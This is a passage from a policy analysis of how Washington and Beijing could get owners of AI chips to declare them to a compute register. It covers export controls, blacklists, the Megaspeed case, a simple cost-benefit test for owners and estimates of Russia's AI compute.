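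The Malaysian site from the discussion of registers has 20,000 H100-equivalents, a Singaporean owner and a Chinese tenant. At about 316 million TPP, it is 26 times over the limit. The owner has until February to apply for a license or drop the tenant, or it can keep quiet. Applying means telling BIS the site, the chips and the user, which is the information a register would need. But applying may lose the owner its only customer, and it could invite an investigation, since Morrison Foerster notes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments of this kind were legal. An owner that expects to need no more American chips, perhaps because it plans to buy Huawei's next, has good reason to keep quiet.

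### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so US export law would not cover them if it applied only to goods made in America. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to a product made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment derives from them. A Taiwanese plant with such equipment needs a US license to send an AI chip to a restricted buyer, even if no American company handles the chip.

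The US government has expanded the rule several times. In December 2024 BIS extended it to more foreign-made items (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). One new version applies to products destined for companies that BIS marks with a "Footnote 5" on its blacklist. BIS added 140 entities to that blacklist the same day, according to *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024). The November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide reach of the version for advanced computing chips.

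Factories and toolmakers enforce the rule because they cannot replace American equipment and software, so the rule could be a basis for declarations. BIS could tell TSMC to ship AI chips only to buyers that had registered with their government, which is roughly how records would start under Plan A. The November rule already tightens one part of this system by leaving factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted data-center chip. An owner refused Nvidia's products will therefore find it harder to have its own design made abroad.

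The rule has little effect on a factory that has already lost its American suppliers or is preparing to. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach US export controls, because the chips had probably been made with American technology. A bank in Singapore might take that warning seriously, but a data center operator in Inner Mongolia would not. The warning also discourages foreign owners of Ascend chips from declaring them to a register, because doing so would give Washington evidence of a possible violation.

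### Blacklists and frozen money

BIS can also target an individual owner by adding it to the Entity List. Suppliers need a license to provide the companies and other bodies on this list with American goods, or with foreign goods under US export controls, and BIS often refuses to grant one. To get declarations, BIS could threaten to list an owner unless it registers its chips within, say, 60 days.

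Owners can respond by moving their business to a subsidiary with a new name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but within weeks it suspended the change (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025) through November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). During such a suspension, BIS has to find and list each new company separately, which takes far longer than registering one.

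The Treasury Department can impose financial sanctions that freeze an owner's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. Foreign banks usually drop a sanctioned customer too, because they need access to dollars and Washington can threaten to sanction them as well. Sanctions would be disastrous for a Gulf fund that buys data centers with borrowed dollars, but they would matter much less to an owner that a state bank finances in rubles or yuan.

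Blacklists and sanctions are most likely to get an owner to declare its chips while they are still only a threat. Once they are imposed, the owner has already suffered the penalty for refusing, and it will declare only if it believes that declaring will get it off the list. BIS does sometimes remove companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* describes how BIS removed a Chinese entity partly because the parties had committed to improving their compliance with export rules. A government that wanted declarations would have to publish its terms for removal in advance, with a date by which it would act on them.

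### Withholding new chips and repairs

Threatening to stop chip sales works on an owner that plans to grow. Guidance that BIS issued on May 31, 2026, leaves Chinese groups little room to grow through foreign subsidiaries. Exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if that company is in another country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). The requirement dates from November 2023, but some companies had apparently assumed it had lapsed.

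An owner content with the chips it has can ignore a sales ban for a while, but Washington could then withhold spare parts, software updates and repairs. Much of this power exists in principle, because US law already forbids companies to service goods they know were exported illegally. BIS has chosen to leave most of it unused. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) reports that, "until further notice", genuine data-center operators need not stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, which leaves BIS free to change this policy later.

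Withholding repairs puts pressure on an owner slowly. If most AI chips fail within about five years, as one commenter on Plan A guessed, a site that can't replace them loses about a fifth of its capacity in the first year. In the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for the first register, it would lose less than 7%. The threat might persuade an owner planning for the next three years, but it won't get a quick declaration from one racing to finish a training run.

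### Rewards for declaring

A government can also press owners by offering them a benefit. The most detailed American design was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 framework that BIS has now formally rescinded. Under the rule, companies could apply to BIS for "validated end user" status, which would let them buy chips without a separate license for each shipment.

The offer would have let a company from almost any country outside the restricted group buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. At the H100 price of about $31,000, that is roughly $10 billion of hardware. The chips would have come out of the company's own allocation, so it would not have had to compete for a share of its host country's quota.

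A higher status let a company build data centers almost anywhere with a single authorization. In return, the company could not place more than 25% of its AI computing power outside a group of close US allies, or 7% or more in any one country outside that group. To stay within those limits and prove it, the company would have had to know where its chips were at all times.

A register should copy BIS's guidance on who applies. In its published answers to questions, BIS said that the compute's owner should submit the application, even if other companies were involved in the data center. An owner that wanted its own allocation therefore had a reason to come forward, and officials did not have to find it first.

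The offer was weak because companies could not rely on it. The Biden administration published the framework in January 2025, and by May the Trump administration had announced that it would not enforce it. A company that had spent those months preparing an application got nothing for it. An owner asked to reveal its sites today would want a reward that would still hold after a change of administration, such as a signed supply contract with Nvidia or a treaty commitment. If chips were delivered in stages as the owner filed each quarterly report, neither side would have to trust the other for more than three months at a time.

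Amnesty may be the most valuable reward for owners of smuggled chips. American companies that report their own export violations can already expect lighter penalties. A joint arrangement could go further by barring the use of any declaration made before a certain date as evidence of how the owner got the chips. This would annoy companies that obeyed the law and lost sales to those that didn't. But if smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI estimates, a register would have a large gap if their owners were afraid to declare them.

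### Bills on chip location

All these methods rely on someone filling in a form truthfully. Members of Congress have proposed getting some of this information from the chip itself. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it has a companion bill in the House. Within 180 days of enactment, exporters would have to equip advanced chips with a way of verifying their location. They would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it shouldn't have or that someone had tampered with it.

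The bill would shift the burden from the owner to the seller, which Washington can regulate. A Singaporean owner could no longer pretend that its chips were in Singapore if they reported that they were in Johor. Like Nvidia's planned location checks, the bill would not cover Huawei's chips and would produce records that Beijing has little reason to trust. It would also not cover chips already sold without location reporting.

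A second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power to control remote access to chips. The House passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The November rule already covers some remote access by regulating the movement of chips. A statute would make that rule easier to defend in court, where a judge might question how BIS can punish chip owners because of their customers after saying for years that renting was not an export.

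### What Beijing can order

The Chinese government can demand declarations at home more easily than Washington can. A commercial data center needs an operating license from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and large projects also need to pass a review of their energy use. The ministry or the energy reviewers could require a chip count before giving approval. The state owns the three big telecom companies, which run many of the country's data centers, so Beijing can instruct their managers to declare. China also requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. That registry covers software, but companies and officials are used to the procedure.

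The authorities have also intervened in chip purchases. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. In the following months regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia products. If regulators can tell ByteDance not to buy certain chips, they can presumably also find out what chips it has.

Such orders work less well when the true answer is embarrassing. Local officials who subsidized a data center may not want Beijing to know that half of it stands idle. A company with smuggled Nvidia chips may worry that a list given to a ministry will end up in Washington. Beijing could promise to pass on only national totals, but then the United States couldn't check them.

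Chinese law also restricts what an owner may tell foreigners. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese cloud company that answered a BIS request for its chip inventory could therefore break Chinese law. American pressure on an owner of chips inside China can achieve little unless Beijing approves the disclosure.

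### Customs, Huawei and rare earths

Customs officers can collect information about chips without relying on the owner to be honest later. Legal imports need a customs declaration, and officers could record serial numbers and buyers' names at the port. They could do the same for Huawei chips leaving China. Chinese customs reportedly stepped up inspections of Nvidia chips at major ports in late 2025, as Beijing pushed companies toward domestic products. Port records would miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies buy and keep abroad. Chips made and installed inside China don't go through customs, so officials would have to record them at the factory.

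Beijing could offer foreign owners access to Chinese chips in return for declaring what they hold. The Export Control Law of 2020 lets it require certificates from foreign users of controlled goods and forbid them to pass the goods on. If it added AI chips to the control list, it could stop Huawei from supplying any buyer that had not declared its entire stock, including Nvidia chips. This would matter most to buyers that cannot get American chips. But Huawei may not have many chips to spare while it is still trying to supply the Chinese market, and a buyer that expects only a few loses little by refusing. The condition would also be unpopular with buyers just as Huawei is looking for customers abroad.

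Rare-earth licensing reaches further but is much harder to target. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets, hard drives and the machines that make chips. Since April 2025 exporters have needed a license for seven of them. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced a far broader system, in effect China's own version of the US foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to ship goods in which listed Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The ministry planned to review uses in advanced chips case by case. In November Beijing suspended the October measures for a year under a trade truce with Washington.

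An application for a rare earth license identifies who will use the material and for what, so Beijing could ask a chipmaker for its customer list in exchange for approval. It could also threaten a host state's manufacturers until the government ordered data centers to declare their chips. An owner whose chips are already in racks hardly needs rare earths, so Beijing would always have to press the owner through someone who does. Much of the harm would fall on makers of cars and wind turbines, which have no AI chips to declare and would ask their governments to retaliate.

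### Whether tools of containment can serve an agreement

Most of these American measures exist to keep China behind. According to its text, the November rule will "undermine" the ability of companies from China and other embargoed countries to get advanced chips remotely. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule, calling China "our foremost enemy" and saying the rule would help protect America's lead, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Beijing has no obvious reason to help enforce a system with that purpose, and Chinese companies have no obvious reason to volunteer information to the officials who run it.

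Under a containment rule, owners are punished for answering truthfully. An operator in Johor that admits to having a Chinese tenant may lose the tenant, while one that hides behind a shell company keeps collecting rent. If this continues for a few years, the owners who matter most to a register will be the most practiced at concealment.

Even so, the two governments have already traded such measures. As parts of the same truce, the United States suspended its rule for subsidiaries and China suspended its October rare-earth controls, both from November 2025. The January 2026 rule went further by offering China chips in return for information about their users. The November rule did not stop the talks either, although it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS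 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent also speaks for Washington on the AI dialogue, so his department is well placed to bargain with the rule.

The Cold War offers a closer precedent. From 1949 the United States and its allies embargoed strategic technology to the Soviet bloc. In the mid-1970s, with that embargo still in force, Washington and Moscow helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to sell certain nuclear goods only to buyers that accepted international inspection of them. The two rivals set common terms for other countries even while denying each other technology. However, the embargo and the nuclear group were separate institutions with separate lists. The nuclear group could also rely on inspectors from an international agency, and no such agency exists for AI chips.

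So the objection is right about the November rule as it stands, but not about licensing in general. BIS can use the same application form to refuse a Chinese tenant or to approve one in return for a declaration. Because it decides case by case, it could start approving declared sites without waiting for Congress. It would have to say so publicly and promise not to use the declarations to punish past conduct. It would also need a way to share the results with Beijing, which will not count chips from a file it isn't allowed to read. US law generally keeps license applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest.

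## Judging which government can press which owner

A threat to withhold Nvidia chips may work on an owner that wants more of them, but not on one that buys from Huawei. The United States and China therefore have to find out what each owner depends on before they can divide up the work of getting declarations.

### What an owner depends on

An analyst assessing one owner has six questions to answer:

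1. Who ultimately owns the chips? The analyst follows the shareholdings upward until they reach a person, a listed company or a state. The home government of that person or company can usually give it orders.
2. Which state hosts the chips? Its officials control the operating permit and often the power connection.
3. Who supplied the chips, and who repairs them? The supplier's government can stop spare parts and software updates.
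4. Who lent the money? A bank that needs dollars will listen to the US Treasury, and a Chinese state bank will listen to Beijing.
5. Who rents the computing power? A government that can order the tenant to leave can take away the owner's income.
6. What chips will the owner need over the next few years, and from whom? The supplier's government will have leverage for as long as the owner keeps buying.

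For each answer, the analyst notes which governments could interfere and estimates what the owner would lose if they did. In the earlier example of the Johor site with 20,000 H100-equivalents, Singapore can give orders to the owner and Malaysia to the operator. Washington can cut off repairs if the chips came from Nvidia, and Beijing can order the only tenant, a Chinese firm, to leave. Neither Washington nor Beijing can do much to the building without Malaysia's help.

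### A test for one owner

The owner's choice can be written as an inequality. This is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it on real owners. An owner declares when

p × L + B > C

C is the harm to an owner from declaring, such as lost customers or the risk of prosecution over how the owner got its chips. L is the additional loss a government can impose on an owner that refuses, and p is the chance that the government detects the refusal and punishes it. B is any reward for declaring.

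Suppose declaring would cost an owner $30 million and p is 0.2. If a government can threaten a loss of $400 million, refusing costs the owner $80 million on average, so it declares. If the government can threaten only $50 million, refusing costs $10 million on average, and the owner refuses unless the reward for declaring exceeds $20 million. Without a reward, the threatened loss would have to exceed $150 million for the owner to declare.

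Real owners don't care only about averages. A small company that a $400 million loss would bankrupt may declare even if p is tiny, while a defense ministry may refuse whatever the penalty because it doesn't want foreigners to read the list. The test is still useful for working out what to change. For example, better detection raises p only for owners that hide their compute. When an owner refuses openly, there is nothing to detect, and p depends entirely on whether a government is willing to punish it.

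Two governments can also succeed together when neither could alone. Suppose Washington could cost the same owner $100 million and Beijing could cost it $60 million, and there is a one-in-five chance that both act. The owner's expected loss is $20 million from Washington's threat and $12 million from Beijing's, and neither is enough to make it declare. The combined expected loss of $32 million is enough.

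For the Johor owner, C could be far more than $30 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, its tenant pays about $350 million a year. If declaring drives the tenant away and the owner needs six months to find another, it loses about $175 million. Suppose an owner caught refusing would lose the same six months' rent and all its chips, worth about $620 million at the 2025 price of an H100. With p at 0.2, refusing would cost $159 million on average, which is less than declaring, so the owner would still keep quiet. Letting a declared tenant stay would remove most of the cost of declaring and is probably easier to arrange than a threat larger than the value of the whole site.

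### Penalties already imposed

L includes only losses that are still to come. Suppose Washington could threaten the owner with a $400 million loss, but then blacklists it, which costs the owner $350 million. Washington can then threaten only the remaining $50 million. The average cost of refusing falls from $80 million to $10 million, so an owner that would have declared before the blacklisting now refuses.

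An offer to lift the penalty counts as a reward. If coming off the blacklist would be worth $100 million to the owner, and the owner sees a 50% chance that officials will keep their promise, B is $50 million. That is enough to get a declaration when added to the remaining $10 million threat. If the owner sees only a 10% chance, B is $10 million and the owner refuses to declare.

Vague threats are also less effective than they sound, because an owner cannot estimate what it would lose. On November 20 Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centers in other countries, but he gave no details and had not briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

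### What 775 data centers show about US reach

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often Washington has a way to press a foreign site. It covers 775 data center projects in 123 countries, not including the United States, with about $360 billion of investment, some of it only planned. In mid-2024, the researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. They then recorded 26 variables for each project from news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and reviewed all the data by hand.

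Most projects do not publish chip counts, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a rough measure of computing power. American companies operate only 18% of the projects, but those projects account for 48% of the investment. Projects operated by Chinese companies account for 5% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment rises to 56% and the Chinese share rounds to zero. The Chinese figures are probably too low because information on projects in China is scarce.

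The study counts a company as an operator if it runs the data center or provides cloud services there, so an American operator may be running chips that a foreign ministry owns. In that case, Washington could demand the operator's records but could not order the ministry to declare the chips.

Washington's advantage is even greater in chip supply. Every AI project for which the researchers found GPU information had American-designed chips. When they finished collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, Washington could therefore have threatened future chip supplies almost anywhere. This may be less true of newer projects, given Huawei's rise in China.

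Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim some legal authority over. They start with the 54% of capacity that Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm, estimates is on American soil, then add the 48% of the rest that is American-operated. This gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76%. For AI data centers, they estimate up to 80%.

Both figures are rough. The researchers found no operator for 36% of the investment, and if American companies run all of it, the 76% would become 93%. Counting the Chinese data centers missing from the data would lower the figure. If American companies run only 30% of foreign capacity, it would be 68%. It cannot fall below 54%, the share in the United States, so most of the 76% is data centers that Washington could require to be declared anyway.

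Legal authority over an operator also does not guarantee leverage over it. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims over American operators with the host countries. A Malaysian court, for example, could forbid an American operator to disclose what its American parent had ordered it to disclose. The operator would then face a penalty whichever order it obeyed, so C would rise along with L.

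An American operator helps Washington most when the chips are already installed abroad, because a ban on new sales puts little pressure on an owner that isn't buying. But the study also found more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. If the owners of those sites stopped needing American chips, a US–China arrangement would depend largely on the owners' own governments.

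### Who owns Megaspeed?

Finding the ultimate owner can take investigators years. Megaspeed International, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. Thairath Online puts the purchases at about 136,000 chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

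Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It was then the Singapore arm of a Chinese gaming company. Thairath Online reports that the gaming company sold it to a British Virgin Islands firm controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. In November 2023 that firm sold it to a shell company owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong.

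Tan was the sole director on record in October 2025, when The Straits Times visited his listed home. A family member said he did not live there, and the family believed he was in China. An interior design firm occupies the registered address of Megaspeed's parent company, Swiftdata (Liang 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*).

The people named in the documents may not be in control. Singaporean investigators treated Huang as Megaspeed's chief executive, chair and key controlling shareholder, according to Park (2026), a Korean journalist citing the Associated Press. Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, traced a network of companies linking Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment, but past investment doesn't prove present control. If Tan is the real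 owner, Singapore is the obvious government to press him, provided he can be found there. If the real owner is someone in China, Beijing would have to apply the pressure.

American officials have made only limited public findings. The Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Huang, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but this promise does not establish that a crime took place.

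In late November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out that BIS did not state that they had diverted any.

On December 8 prosecutors accused three men of conspiring to divert Nvidia-equipped servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). One defendant, Shuwei Shao, allegedly used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao is a fugitive, another defendant is at large and the third is awaiting trial. No court has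 yet tested these allegations, and Megaspeed is not a defendant.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). By November 2026 it had hired outside lawyers and begun an internal investigation.

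### Pressing Megaspeed without knowing its owner

Megaspeed came under pressure even though its ownership was unclear. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In February 2026, BDC, a data center company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, told its lenders that it had given all 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed to an American tenant, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). After the Entity List decision, Malaysia advised data centers to cut links with the blacklisted firms, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026).

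By then Megaspeed had already lost its chip supplier and a large block of space, so the blacklisting probably did less damage than it would have earlier. If BIS had wanted a full inventory of the company's chips, it would have had more leverage in the spring of 2025, when Megaspeed still had both the supplier and the space.

China may have had leverage through Megaspeed's customers. *MegaSpeed*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, identifies Alibaba as the primary one. If the review is right, Beijing could have threatened most of Megaspeed's income by giving an order to a single Chinese company. Both governments could then have pressed Megaspeed, Washington through its suppliers and Beijing through its customers.

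Other owners can use the case to estimate p. More than a year passed between the start of the investigation and the blacklisting, and Commerce reportedly halted the investigation for a time after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). The official account includes no halt, and House Democrats have asked for the records. The Justice Department says 17 people have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. That is few enough, given Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China, that many owners could expect to get away with smuggling.

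### Four types of owner

Whether Washington or Beijing can press an owner harder depends on the type of owner. The table gives a judgment for each of four types, assuming a register that both governments want filled.

| Owner | Washington's main leverage | Beijing's main leverage | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud firm abroad | Orders to the parent company | The firm's business in China, if it has any | Declares if US law requires it |
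| Gulf state fund | Future Nvidia chips and access to dollars | Huawei chips and oil purchases | Declares while it still wants American chips |
| Chinese firm's overseas subsidiary | Threats to its suppliers, landlord and host state | Orders to the parent company | Declares if Beijing insists |
| Sanctioned state company | An offer to lift sanctions | Chips, parts and loans | Refuses unless Beijing presses or the offer is credible |

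The promise of future chips matters most for the Gulf fund. The United Arab Emirates' May 2025 deal with Washington includes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*. Even at the H100's price, a year's chips would cost about $15.5 billion. If the fund expected a 10% profit on them, losing one year's delivery would cost it $1.55 billion. If declaring cost $30 million, a 2% chance of losing that delivery for not declaring would be enough to make the fund declare. Washington's leverage shrinks with each shipment, so it would need to settle the terms of disclosure before the last chips arrive.

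A Chinese company's overseas subsidiary can expect to buy fewer American chips, because exporters already need a license to sell it advanced ones. The United States has added Apex Enterprise Solutions to the Entity List, along with Megaspeed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes Apex as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Washington now has less to threaten Apex with, but Beijing can still press it through Alibaba.

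The government behind a sanctioned state company, such as one in Russia, may care more about secrecy than money, so even a generous offer of sanctions relief could fail to get the company to declare its compute.

### When only one government has leverage

Suppose only Beijing can press a particular state company, and Beijing reports that the company has declared 12,000 chips. Washington cannot make the company answer again. If the true number is 30,000, the company may have lied to Beijing, or Beijing may have known the truth and passed on the lower figure. And if Beijing reports that the company refused, Washington can't tell whether Chinese officials threatened to cut off the company's supplies or only asked it to declare.

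In much of the world, Beijing would have to rely on Washington. By Richardson and colleagues' measure, the data centers that American companies operate outside the United States represent nearly ten times as much investment as those Chinese companies operate there. The true ratio is probably smaller, but Chinese officials would still have to trust Washington about many sites. They could reasonably suspect it of going easy on a Gulf fund that rents chips to American developers.

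Washington could therefore get declarations from owners that Beijing can't reach, in exchange for Beijing doing the same. To stop either government from altering the figures, they could require owners to send identical declarations, with serial numbers, to both at the same time. A government could still coach an owner on what to leave out, or not press very hard. Pressing a friendly state's company uses up goodwill, and Beijing may decide that a more complete register is not worth that loss.

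## Compute in Russia

Russia has far fewer AI chips than the United States or China. Most of its known chips belong to companies and institutions that the Russian state owns or can give orders to, so the Kremlin largely determines whether they appear in a register.

### Who owns the chips

The best-known owners of compute in Russia are Sber and Yandex. Sber is the country's largest bank, and the state holds just over half its shares. Yandex is the country's leading internet company, which Russian investors bought from its Dutch parent in 2024. The five supercomputers the two companies have disclosed run mainly on American chips and date from before the main sanctions, according to an August 2026 article on the Chinese news portal ifeng.com. The table converts their chips to H100 equivalents using Nvidia's ratings for 16-bit arithmetic, which put an A100 at about a third of an H100 and the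 older V100 at about an eighth.

| Machine | Owner | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 A100s | 502 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 A100s | 346 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 A100s | 343 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 792 A100s | 250 |
| Christofari | Sber | 1,200 V100s | 152 |
| Total | | 5,768 | 1,593 |

Moscow State University has a newer machine, MSU-270, and is much more secretive about it. It should be on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers but is not, according to T-invariant's *"Sunny Peak" of Sparrow Hills* (2024). President Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova heads the university's AI institute, where all four laboratories do work with both civilian and military uses. Only a small group of people may use the machine. Staff at the university's computing center, who built its first three supercomputers, learned of the launch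 from the news, according to T-invariant's *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips*.

The university has advertised 400 petaflops for AI work, or 400 million billion operations per second. That would equal about 400 H100s at 16-bit precision, but only about 100 if the university used Nvidia's highest 8-bit figure, which is four times the 16-bit one.

Government-affiliated bodies ordered more than half of the data centers built in Russia in 2024, according to The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk*, though many of these would hold ordinary servers. There is no public count for the armed forces and intelligence services. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a reconnaissance drone that navigates with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module for robots. The module is far too weak to be worth registering, but its software has to be trained on larger machines. A university or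 commercial data center could do that training for the army on chips that no military body owns.

### How American chips get in

Before 2022, a Russian company with enough money could order 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, and the vendors would deliver, install and tune the machines, according to T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025). Sanctions imposed after the invasion of Ukraine ended those sales, and Russian buyers turned to middlemen in third countries.

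The largest known case of AI servers being shipped to Russia dates from 2024. That October, Bloomberg reported from trade records that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had sent Russia 1,111 of Dell's top AI servers between April and August for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight Nvidia or AMD chips, so the shipments could have included almost 8,900. The US Treasury sanctioned Shreya within days.

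This trade has since shrunk. Gray-market deliveries of GPU servers fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and the wait grew from two months to six, according to figures from the Russian firm Kodik in CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). A Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data also found that annual imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI had fallen 84% from their prewar level, according to To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. Neither set of figures is firm, because Kodik is a single company and trade statistics miss any server that crosses a border under a false description.

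The tender documents for MSU-270, a supercomputer at Moscow State University, contained such a false description. The university bought its Nvidia chips through a Chinese company, and the documents listed every component under an invented brand, "SOLAR PEAK", so a customs officer who searched the records for "Nvidia" would have found nothing. T-invariant identified the parts from the specifications of the cables, nodes and modules.

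Russian companies build other Western chips into machines they sell as their own. In December 2025 Delta Computers unveiled the Delta Sprut XL, which it markets as the country's most powerful AI platform. Its datasheet lists support for up to 20 Nvidia H200s, which US rules forbid anyone to export to Russia, as Sokolov found. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same rated speed, so one full Sprut XL would exceed the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The datasheet doesn't include sales figures.

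### The turn to Chinese suppliers

Russia can't replace these chips with its own. CNews reported that a government working group proposed in October 2026 to allow foreign AI hardware in state and critical systems because there is no domestic alternative. Russia's new state chip company plans to have a factory for 14-nanometer chips in 2036, rather than in 2030 as previously planned. Leading manufacturers reached that technology around 2014. In the meantime, the company wants to buy stakes in small and medium-sized Chinese chip factories, according to Rong Zhihui (2026) in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*.

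Chinese AI chips have begun to arrive in Russia. VTB, a large state-controlled bank, started installing graphics processors "of Chinese origin" in March 2026 and uses them for speech recognition, computer vision and text analysis. It has not published how many it has or who made them. An engineer who spoke to T-invariant thought such chips were workable for running existing models but made it significantly harder to create new ones.

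German Gref, chief executive of the Russian bank Sber, told state television in May that he hoped to run GigaChat, the bank's flagship AI model, on Chinese chips. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order the same chips, Huawei's Ascend 950s. Gref's talks in China were inconclusive, according to a person with knowledge of them cited in AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Epoch AI still assigns every Ascend chip to Chinese customers because it has seen no evidence of significant sales abroad.

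Russia depends more heavily on Chinese software. T-Bank built its language models on Alibaba's Qwen and says this saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* reports that Yandex and Sber have also released products based on Chinese models. Using these models reduces the number of chips Russia needs, but it gives Beijing little leverage, because Beijing cannot take back models that Russian companies have already downloaded.

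### Estimating the total

No research group seems to have published a Russian total in H100-equivalents, so any figure has to come from partial counts. The five machines in the table add up to about 1,600 H100-equivalents, which is a minimum for the country if they all still work.

An industry estimate is somewhat higher. Russian data centers held only about 10,000 graphics processors in early 2025, and the most popular models for AI were the A100 and the H100, according to www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025). If that number includes the 5,768 chips in the table, another 4,232 remain. The total would be about 2,900 H100-equivalents if all 4,232 were A100s and 5,800 if all were H100s.

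The customs records don't fit this estimate. Shreya's shipments alone could have held twice as many chips as the 4,232 left over. Many of those servers may still have been in boxes in early 2025, traders may have sent them on to another country, or the industry estimate may be too low. Kodik says that "thousands" of GPU servers arrived in 2024. If there were 3,000, each with eight H100s, they would have held 24,000 chips. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a likely value, because many GPU servers carry fewer or weaker chips.

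Use of GPU cloud services in Russia grew about sixfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to a cloud provider's study reported in ServerNews' *Спрос на GPU-инфраструктуру в России за год взлетел в шесть раз* (2026). Either only tens of servers were arriving and the providers already had many idle chips, or more hardware is entering Russia than Kodik can see.

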